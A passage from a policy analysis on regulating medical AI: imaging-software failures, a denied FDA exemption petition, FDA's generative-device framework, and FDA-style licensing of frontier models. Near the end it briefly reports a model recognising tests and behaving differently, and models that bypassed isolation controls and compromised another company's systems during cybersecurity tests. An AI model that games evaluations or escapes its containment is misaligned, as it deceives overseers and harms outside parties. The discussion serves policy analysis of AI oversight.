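Researchers have measured two problems that could cause such failures. One is that software often performs worse on images from hospitals that did not supply its training data. Windecker and colleagues cite the usual reasons, which are differences in patients, equipment and how staff take the images, and note that any of these can also change over time at a single hospital. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Accuracy fell for 81% of them, and for 24% it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to make a good product mediocre.

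*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows one way an imaging model can become less accurate at a new hospital. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from two US hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34% of its images and the other in about 1%. The area under the curve was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third. A network could also identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so it could score well by recognizing the system with more pneumonia rather than the disease itself.

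Most of these algorithms were research models, and products on sale may do better because regulators ask for tests on independent data. The loss is still a reason to keep checking software after installation. FDA scientists did some of this work, such as checking whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. Reuters reported that their unit had about 40 people in early 2025 and lost about 15 in that year's staff cuts. A government spokesperson said FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others.

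The other problem is over-reliance on AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

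This seems to conflict with the teleradiology survey, in which hardly any radiologists trusted software that contradicted their first impression. Both results can be true, because a radiologist with a firm opinion may ignore the software, while one who is unsure or sees the suggestion first may follow it. People may also trust software more than they say. The experiment took place outside the clinic and a wrong grade had no consequences, so the effect may be smaller with real patients.

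The two problems make each other worse. If a program becomes less accurate at a new hospital, the doctors who trust it most will repeat more of its errors, and those errors will be recorded as the doctors' own.

### Whether harm can be compared across the three markets

The public records don't allow it.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hospitals must report | Deaths and serious injuries | Varies by country | Deaths, serious injuries and events that could have led to them |
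| Individual reports open to the public | Yes | No | No |
| Published findings on AI devices | 43 of 903 recalled by August 2024 | 179 notices about 39 of the same 903 devices | No safety recall found among 154 by mid-2025 |

The European figure comes from a search that began with FDA's list, so it leaves out every product sold only in Europe. Any of those products that could not have met FDA's requirements matter most for this question. The figure also includes notices from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

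China's count of zero recalls means little, because we would expect only about three recalls among 154 devices even if Chinese devices had the same recall rate as standalone AI software in the United States.

None of the three records shows how many patients the software was used on, so even complete counts would not give a rate of harm. A country's recall count also reflects its surveillance as much as its products. A regulator that improved its surveillance would probably see more recalls at first, so a high count is poor evidence that its premarket rules are too light. A better comparison would run one product sold in several markets on scans from each and check its results against later diagnoses.

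## The 2025 petition to exempt radiology AI from FDA review

On October 22, 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads chest X-rays and brain CT scans, petitioned FDA to let experienced makers skip 510(k) review for some new products and instead monitor those products after sale. FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026.

The company used an unusual legal route, a provision of US device law that lets any interested person ask FDA to exempt a type of Class II device from 510(k) review. The exemption takes effect automatically if FDA doesn't respond within 180 days. FDA published its notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025) on December 29 and took comments until February 27. It had until about April 20 to decide.

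Some observers thought FDA might grant the petition. The Trump administration had promised deregulation, and *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that the new head of FDA's digital health center was a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The first Trump administration had also proposed ending 510(k) review for a range of imaging AI in January 2021, but the Biden administration withdrew the plan three months later. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported that one criticism of the plan was its use of reports in the MAUDE database to judge safety.

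### What the petition would have changed

The petition covered four types of software: detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx), products that do both, and triage (CADt). They make up about 15% of the clearances on FDA's list of AI devices, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. A maker with one triage clearance could have sold more triage products without a new 510(k). A maker with one clearance for any of the other three types could have sold new products of all three. For example, a company whose only clearance was for marking spots on chest X-rays could have sold software that estimates the cancer risk of lung nodules on CT.

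The existing special controls would have stayed in force, including the accuracy tests and reader studies, along with the rules on manufacturing quality and reporting of harm. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists the conditions that the petition would have added:

- The maker must have a plan for the period after sale, including performance monitoring.
- The software must be able to export its results, so that others can check them.
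- Users must be able to open the instructions from within the software.
- The maker may sell only to sites that train staff on the device and identify which users can interpret the images without it.

Makers would still have had to test their products, but FDA would not have checked the tests before sale. According to the petition, makers would also gain more freedom in how they tested and could, for instance, run one study covering many findings at once, which would be closer to clinical practice.

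### The argument for monitoring instead of review

Harrison.ai argued that a company with one clearance has shown that its development process works, so reviewing its next product adds little. Lunit, another maker of imaging AI, agreed in its comment that repeated review brings "diminishing returns for safety" while raising costs. Lunit also liked that the exemption would keep out companies without a track record, which may improve safety but would also protect established companies from new competitors.

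The petition also argued that Americans get less capable products because the cost of clearance leads makers to cut their software down for the US market. It reproduced a chart by the radiologist Keith Dreyer comparing the findings available in the United States and elsewhere (Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), Dreyer and a colleague later gave the best-known example, Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software, which can identify 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. They disclose ties to the company through board service and joint research, but other companies, including AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim, also said their US products were much narrower than their European ones (Innolitics, 2026).

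The gap is real, but it doesn't show that American patients are worse off. Suppose a program has a specificity of 99% for each finding and its errors are independent. It would falsely flag at least one finding on about 5% of X-rays from healthy people if it checked for 5 findings, and on about 71% if it checked for 124. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a broad product needs more testing than a narrow one. Dreyer and his colleague give no figures on whether the additional 119 findings have improved anyone's care.

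Their other examples are even less relevant. They cite a review in which 97% of eye-disease AI devices were available in the EU and 8% in the United States, figures that match those for the 36 products Ong and colleagues examined. In that review, all seven products without a published performance study were on sale in Europe. The remaining examples come from pathology and skin cancer, which the petition didn't cover.

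Harrison.ai also says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and attributes this to regulation. Regulation is probably not the whole explanation, because many English hospitals took more than a year to start using chest software that was already authorized and funded.

The better argument for monitoring is that it can show how software performs on a hospital's own scanners and whether its accuracy falls over time, which a reader study can't. A regulator that reviews software mostly before sale will also tend to refuse approval when in doubt. Dreyer and his colleague point out that doctors are licensed and then reevaluated throughout their careers. But monitoring works only if someone can link the software's results to later diagnoses, which few hospitals can do, and patients are exposed to any problem until someone finds it. The first large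 study showing the older mammography software's extra false alarms came nine years after its approval.

### Objections, and changes that critics would accept

The FDA received more than 45 comments, or 48 by Harrison.ai's count. Most opposed the petition, according to Carey. Innolitics reviewed 20 of them and found 6 in support, 8 in support with conditions and 6 against. The two accounts differ partly because of which comments Innolitics read and how it classified them. For example, Innolitics counted the American College of Radiology as an opponent, although the college took no final position in its letter and devoted more than half of it to how to improve the exemption.

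The college's members doubted that one clearance shows a maker can handle other body parts and types of scan. They also feared "strategic" applications, in which a company gets a simple product cleared to sell a harder one without review. The college therefore proposed requiring the earlier clearance to be for the same type of device, a similar kind of image and a similar kind of AI. Under this proposal, a company with a cleared program for flat chest X-rays could not sell one for three-dimensional CT without review, but a company with a cleared chest CT program could sell an abdominal CT program without review.

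The college also worried that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, the main public source on how these products perform. It asked for a public information sheet on each exempt device, published monitoring results and a confidential file of test evidence that FDA could read without an inspection. It wanted every site using an exempt device to join an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry and offers it as an example, so it has an interest in this proposal, but an outside registry would address the weakness of letting makers monitor themselves.

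The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption outright in its comment (RSNA 2026). It argued that the software can fail silently, through missed findings or delayed diagnoses, and that success with mammograms is weak evidence of success with lung nodules because the patients, images and sources of error differ. But it agreed with Harrison.ai that the present rules suit products that never change. It proposed instead to make change control plans mandatory, require makers to publish a history of each version, and let hospitals as well as makers report drops in performance directly to FDA.

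The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, went further in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It cited the older mammography software, which became widespread before anyone had shown that it helped patients. That software had passed FDA's strictest review process, so the example also counts against relying on FDA review. The center would accept exemptions for clearly low-risk tools tested at several sites. For software that influences diagnosis, it wanted prospective evidence of benefit to patients, which is more than FDA now requires of most products it reviews.

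Companies were also divided. RevealDx, which had just received a clearance, said exempting some of these products could be dangerous, while Quibim supported the petition on the condition that transparency and training be mandatory.

### How well FDA's reasons hold up

Before exempting a Class II device, FDA normally considers whether the device type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established, whether users would notice a harmful change before it caused injury, and whether changes could move the device into another class. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that FDA found problems on these points and also argued that the law did not allow the exemption.

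**One clearance does not prove skill at the next task.** FDA said that a clearance shows only that one device is equivalent to another. The next product may need different images, different clinical experts and a different way of establishing who has the disease. This objection is convincing, because FDA had accepted a wrist-fracture program as the predicate for Transpara only with separate tests on mammograms, and those tests were the main evidence. The objection is weaker for a maker with several clearances for nearly the same task, and the college's narrower rules would address much of it.

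FDA pointed to one product code in which it had put on hold every application it later cleared, partly because of flaws in performance testing. Many of those makers already had an authorized product of this kind, which undercuts the claim that earlier clearance makes further review unnecessary.

Harrison.ai blames the holds on the evidence FDA demands. It describes the figure in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* as covering all applications filed, but according to Carey, the figure covers only those that FDA cleared. It therefore leaves out products that makers withdrew or FDA refused, which could be the best evidence that review protects patients. Every product counted eventually satisfied FDA, so the value of the holds depends on what the makers changed to get clearance. Harrison.ai points out that FDA doesn't track how often makers remove findings in response to its feedback. Such records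 would help to settle how valuable the holds are, provided they also showed how the removed findings had performed.

**Radiologists can't always see an error on the image.** The petition claimed that users can readily detect changes that affect safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. FDA answered that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has misled a doctor. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, it often takes a biopsy to find out whether the mark is correct. This is FDA's strongest point, and it is supported by the difficulty of tracing missed cancers back to software. But the same problem arises with cleared products whose accuracy falls after sale, which a review before sale can't detect.

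**The petition included no process for FDA to evaluate monitoring plans.** Each maker would have assessed its own product's risk and chosen a plan to match. The college's confidential files and public summaries might have fixed this, but they would have brought back some of the review. More seriously, FDA would have had to rely on surveillance it knows to be weak. STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, wrote that FDA itself had recognized that its mechanisms were inadequate. Still, most cleared products have no comparable monitoring requirement, so the petition offered FDA more information after sale than it gets now.

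FDA also rejected the argument that few reports of harm mean little risk. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) reports FDA's points that nobody records failures such as false positives as adverse events, and that its own review may be one reason recalls are rare. In 2018, however, FDA had cited a nearly empty harm record to support moving mammography detection software to a lower risk class. That software still needed 510(k) clearance, so misjudging its risk would have mattered less, but the record was no better as evidence of safety.

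### What the denial establishes

The legal test is whether review is necessary to assure safety and effectiveness, and the letter gives good reasons to think that Harrison.ai had not shown that it was unnecessary. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) observes that the company's reasoning could also apply beyond radiology, to every Class II device.

The letter does not measure how much harm review prevents. Nobody has compared similar products that did and did not go through FDA review, and the holds show that reviewers found faults but not whether those faults would have harmed patients. Harrison.ai may be better placed than FDA to supply some of the missing evidence. It says that more than 1,000 sites use its products, including over 40 NHS trusts, and it wants FDA to give more weight to data from abroad. Comparing the results of its 124-finding software with patients' later diagnoses would show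 which findings help and which mostly produce false alarms. Good results for such a broad product would give much stronger support to the claim that US rules deprive patients of something useful.

The company also asks FDA to accept tests of the software alone, instead of reader studies, as the main evidence, arguing that clinicians check the software's output. In the qXR reader study, radiologists using the software were much less accurate than the software alone, so testing only the software would have greatly overstated the accuracy that patients would get.

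### What FDA offered instead

FDA recommended two existing options, the change control plan and the Q-Submission program, which lets a maker discuss a product with FDA before applying.

A change control plan could replace some of the repeat applications that Lunit complained about. Harrison.ai says the plans don't solve the main problem, because a product that covers many findings still faces the same demands for evidence. Harrison.ai describes the demands fairly, but they are a problem only if they are too high. Makers still use the plans sparingly. Innolitics found a reference to one for 12 of the 86 AI devices FDA authorized between April and June 2026.

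Discussions before an application might do more for broad products, since a maker could settle a study's design before paying for it. Harrison.ai wants a formal way to object at that stage when it thinks FDA is asking for an unnecessarily expensive study. This would leave review in place and could reduce later holds, if disagreements over study design cause many of them.

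## Generative models in radiology and in hospitals

The software in Harrison.ai's petition marks, scores or sorts images. The company is also developing a program that drafts the radiologist's whole report, which is harder to regulate. Meanwhile, doctors and hospitals have adopted language models that device law barely covers.

### Why a drafted report is hard to test

A generative model composes new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. A lung nodule detector marks suspected nodules on a chest CT, and each mark is right or wrong, so its maker can calculate sensitivity and specificity. A report drafted by a generative model can miss a nodule, invent one, put it in the wrong lung, or wrongly describe it as having grown since last year. Two good radiologists would also word a report on the same scan differently, so there is no single correct text to compare the draft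 with.

If doctors can also ask the program questions, its maker can't list the inputs in advance. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The answers can also vary between runs. If a particular fracture appears in 95% of a program's drafts of the same scan, and the runs are independent, it will appear in all of five drafts only 77% of the time. A test that runs each scan once can therefore make the program look more dependable than it is.

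Many makers build on another company's model, and that company may update it without asking them. A change control plan, however, assumes that the maker decides when its software changes.

These problems come from open-ended output rather than from foundation models themselves, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In early 2025 the radiology AI company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures on CT and is built on its own foundation model. The software produced an ordinary triage alert, so the usual tests still worked.

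### What FDA has authorized

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative ones. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, FDA's clearance on December 23, 2025 of a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model. The two sources may disagree only about what counts as generative. According to Innolitics, the language model converses with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

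Report-drafting software has advanced no further than breakthrough designation, which gives a maker priority review and closer contact with the FDA but no permission to sell. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have the designation for programs that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. Harrison.ai announced in November 2026 that it had received the designation too. Its program uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history, and the radiologist edits and approves every draft.

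The company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that the drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. In an internal test on 14 types of urgent finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when reading alone. Like Burhenne's estimate for ImageChecker, the second figure doesn't account for whether a radiologist would believe the software's findings. The release also doesn't report how often the drafts included false findings.

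Harrison.ai adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received authorization, compared with two of its own four. The 16% understates how many will eventually be authorized, because it includes recently designated devices whose makers have had little time to apply.

### How Chinese and European device law apply

In China, a program that drafts diagnostic findings would probably go into Class III and need a registration trial. Enrolling enough patients would be difficult. NMPA's worked example for lung nodules requires 62 patients with the abnormality. At that rate, a program covering 30 findings would need about 1,900, unless many patients had several findings at once. Harrison.ai made a similar complaint about its 124-finding software in the United States.

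In Europe, software that drafts radiology reports provides information for diagnosis, so Rule 11 places it in at least Class IIa and a notified body must assess it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply from August 2028. European law also defines a medical device by the purpose its maker gives it, so a general chatbot that its developer doesn't sell for medical use is not a medical device, even if a doctor uses it as one.

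Under a further exception in the MDR, a hospital may use software without a CE mark if it made the software for itself, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and the hospital documents the design and doesn't pass the software to another organization. The exception gets narrower as companies bring comparable products to market.

### FDA's two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

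FDA proposes to place each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of FDA's examples:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
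|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

FDA would expect more evidence for functions that rank higher on both axes. A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not lower the software's level. FDA would judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, since a chat that begins with general information can end in advice to act. It would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as harm.

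A drafted radiology report is hard to classify. It only provides text, and a radiologist has to approve it, which suggests that it has little independence. But it saves time because the radiologist starts with the draft instead of a blank page. English hospitals told staff to finish their own reading before looking at the chest software's result, and a radiologist who did that with a draft would save much less time. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists mostly gave wrong answers when the suggestion was wrong. Approval is therefore weaker supervision than it appears, and the consequences of a missed brain bleed can be as severe as any in FDA's table.

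Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. FDA's discussion paper also does not settle which generative tools are devices, a question that matters most to companies trying to stay outside the rules.

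### Benchmarks, then confirmation in the clinic

For review before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams that test a sample of their knowledge and judgment, since no exam can cover every patient they will meet, and then practice under supervision.

The exam stage is benchmarking, in which the finished product, not the underlying model, is run on large sets of test cases without involving patients. The ten proposed elements cover safety, clinical skill, performance across different users and patients, and the behavior of software that performs multistep tasks. For example, FDA would test whether a device recognizes an emergency, indicates when it is uncertain, stays within its intended purpose when users try to push it further, and gives consistent results when run repeatedly.

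The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which FDA lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor:

1. Running the device on stored data from real patients.
2. Running it on current patients while hiding the output from the staff who treat them.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Carrying out a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

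FDA wouldn't ask for a prospective study in every case. Where an answer has no single correct form, it might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a clinician of median skill. FDA would also accept grading by another language model, if that model is independent of the company.

Benchmarks detect common errors better than rare ones. If a program makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. On the 7 million chest X-rays the NHS takes each year, that would be up to 21,000 dangerous errors. Another weakness, which FDA acknowledges, is that a foundation model may have seen the questions in a public test set during training.

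Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds the methods reasonable but thinks FDA skipped an earlier step by not discussing how to write a specification for software whose output varies. A maker normally derives its pass mark from a specification of what the device should do.

### More monitoring for less certainty before sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift in performance.

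This resembles the trade that Harrison.ai offered and FDA refused in April, except that FDA would still review the product and the monitoring plan before sale. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and so has a commercial interest, strongly supports the idea because a company must pay for pre-sale studies before it has any revenue. Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

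Monitoring should work better for invented findings than for missed early cancers. A clinician who compares a draft with the image can usually spot an invented finding at once. If the share of reports with invented findings rose from 0.5% to 1%, a random sample of roughly 1,600 reports would probably reveal the increase, and a company with many customers could manage a sample of that size. But a reviewer may miss an early cancer that the draft also missed, so finding those errors still depends on linking reports to later diagnoses.

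For devices built on another company's model, FDA suggests a voluntary foundation model file. The model's developer would give FDA confidential information on its architecture, training data, known medical failures and plans for announcing updates, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for suppliers of ingredients such as gel capsules. The file would not authorize the model for any use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product works. FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. The maker of a hospital program is a small customer for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so device makers may have to rely on contracts that fix the model's version.

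### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, over ten times as many as on Harrison.ai's petition. Many respondents accepted the two axes and argued about how FDA would use them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to assign its risk class or review route. It asks for objective criteria, because two companies might now place similar products differently, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around them. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default and prefers tests of specific tasks to a general notion of competency. Task-specific tests suit radiology well, because a high average score across medical knowledge would be little evidence that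 a program can detect a collapsed lung.

The telemedicine lobby ATA Action wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would actually get without it, which may be a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a fair standard for judging benefit, and it could apply to radiology, where reporting times for Medicare outpatients roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to research cited in Harrison.ai's release. But faster reports don't always lead to faster care. In LungIMPACT, reports came 13 hours sooner, but cancer was not diagnosed any earlier.

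Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would reverse the usual pattern, in which a software error is recorded as the doctor's. Device companies may resist the cost. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in general, device companies opposed universal post-sale requirements, while patients wanted stronger reporting (MedTech Dive, 2025).

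FDA's formal rules may be years away. The agency published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. Covington observes that in the meantime FDA made policy through individual decisions, including those on the first change control plans in 2020. The first report-drafting program FDA authorizes could set the standard in the same way, especially if it takes the De Novo route.

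### Tools in use without authorization

Companies can already sell generative software to American hospitals if it avoids regulated functions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most such tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". They handle administrative work or help staff follow established guidelines. The boundary is fairly clear in radiology, since US law exempts some software that advises doctors but not software that analyzes medical images. A program that summarizes a radiologist's dictated findings may escape review because it works only on text, while one that writes the findings from the scan is subject to review.

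Through its TEMPO pilot, FDA also lets selected companies collect data from real patients without the prior authorization it normally requires. One participant, Limbic, offers talking therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

General chatbots are outside FDA's remit, but doctors use them. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024) and found that one in five used such tools in clinical practice. More than a quarter of those users asked the tools for possible diagnoses. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't give a precise rate, and use has probably grown since.

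In early 2025, hospitals in China began installing DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers. By that spring, about 300 hospitals reportedly used them. That is under 1% of China's hospitals, and doctors may not consult an installed model for diagnoses. It is still a very fast start compared with imaging software, for which the NMPA approved 14 lung nodule detectors in more than five years. In the JAMA commentary *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems*, Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2025) warned that the models could give plausible but false answers.

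The rules on these models mostly concern how people use them. China's 2022 rules for online medical care forbid AI from replacing a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they probably don't apply to a model that only hospital staff can use. If a hospital's model interprets scans, device law should apply to it, but enforcement depends on someone noticing that staff are using it that way.

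The trial evidence is mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Radiologists in the qXR reader study also used only part of what the software offered.

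Failures rarely reach official records because the systems for reporting device problems do not cover products that aren't devices. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who had poisoned himself with sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT how to replace the salt in his diet. They never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what the chatbot had advised.

### Whether the fastest deployment is outside device rules

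Lighter regulation probably does speed the deployment of generative models for text and conversation, but it explains only part of the difference in speed. A doctor can open a chatbot in a browser without a tender, a link to the image archive or a committee's approval. The English chest program needed all three, and they took longer than a typical FDA review.

Report drafting allows a closer comparison, because a hospital network has used it on real patients without a commercial authorization. Northwestern Medicine, in the Chicago area, built its own model to draft X-ray reports and began using it in late 2023. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared about 12,000 X-rays reported with the drafts to a similar number reported without them. Reporting took 15.5% less time with the drafts, and other radiologists who reviewed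 800 of the reports found no difference in accuracy. The time saving is about a third of what Harrison.ai found in its pilot reader study. The comparison was not randomized, and 800 reports are too few to rule out a small rise in serious errors.

Northwestern's patients thus got the technology in late 2023, while three years later no company had permission to sell it in the United States. Few other hospitals have the engineers and data to build their own. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed that Congress write rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves, separate from the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Hospitals can now run such models without publishing anything about them, so nobody knows how many hospitals use one.

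## Proposals to license advanced AI the way medical products are licensed

FDA's discussion paper on generative devices covers only products with a medical purpose. Since 2023, some researchers and politicians have wanted a regulator to review the most powerful general-purpose models before release, whatever people use them for. That year the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing.

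Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the FDA's core method as approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Requiring tests without the power to refuse permission is weaker. A 2023 US executive order, for example, made developers report some test results to the government but did not make permission to release a model depend on them.

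The combination also leads companies to test more, because a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for itself. A company that expects to bring more products to the same regulator has reason to keep its trust. ScreenPoint, for example, received seven clearances in six years.

### What the proposals would copy

The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) starts from FDA's rules for high-risk devices and applies them along the AI supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that build on it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws mainly on drugs. It praises FDA for forcing companies to produce knowledge about their products, and argues that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together. It also argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work. *Certified Safe*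 (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but lists measures that governments should pursue first.

| Element | In medicine | Possible version for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Permission before sale | Permission before release, or before a large training run |
| Burden of proof | The maker runs the studies and submits the results | The developer shows that the risks are acceptable |
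| Staged trials | Small toxicity trials, then larger trials in patients | Tests in isolation, then use by staff, then general release |
| Conditional approval | Sale now, with further studies due later | Release to some users, with further tests due later |
| Monitoring | Adverse event reports, inspections, studies after sale | Incident reports, usage logs, outside audits |
| Withdrawal | Recall or removal from the market | Shutting off access |

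Conditional approval has a poor record even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct further studies. An AI developer that plans to replace its model within a year would have even less reason to finish such studies.

Withdrawal could work better for some AI models than for devices. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it off for everyone at once, whereas a device recall depends on hospitals acting on it. But nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download.

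### Where the medical analogy breaks down

A device application names a use, a group of patients and the people who will operate the device. FDA could judge Transpara on 240 mammograms because it only had to decide whether radiologists read mammograms better with the program. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. Other companies can train it further or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The developer has the technical information, but the company that deploys the model may make the decisions that determine the risk.

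Experts convened by the AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA's approach suits applications of AI better than the models underlying them, because a model's harms may be impossible to list in advance (*FDA for AI*, 2024). On that view, a regulator could license a program that drafts X-ray reports much more easily than the language model inside it.

The second difficulty is measuring risk. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have tests and statistics for it. Imaging software misses cancers or raises false alarms, and researchers can count both. Regulators of frontier models may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms they can list, and there may be other harms that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a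 severe enough fall in house prices.

Even a harm that testers can define may be too rare for them to find. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10 million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 30 million conversations without such an error. At that rate, the model would make ten dangerous errors in a day of 100 million conversations. Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate from a sample, because people attempting it look for inputs that make the model fail.

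Frontier models also become too capable for their tests to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those results, though it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities had become harder to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses another problem, that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Mammography software may do badly on a new hospital's images, but not because it recognized its earlier tests and behaved better in them.

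Finally, a frontier model can cause harm before anyone sells it. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models running with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls isolating them and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Approval required only before sale would have come too late to prevent this. Carpenter and Ezell add that a thief could use a stolen model, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centers. Medicine has a partial precedent, since US companies need the FDA's permission before testing a new drug on people.

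Drug regulation also relies on people outside the regulator. Doctors control prescriptions, and insurers rarely pay for illegal products. AI has few such checks so far, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators might notice an unreported run.

### Delay, capture and competitiveness

Critics of licensing fear that it would slow useful products, protect large companies and push development abroad. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the delay to the required experiments and only a little to the regulator's decision. The imaging record is consistent with this, since a typical FDA clearance takes months and the Swedish mammography trial took almost five years. No developer would wait five years to release a model that it expects to replace within months, so a workable licensing system would have to rely on tests that take weeks.

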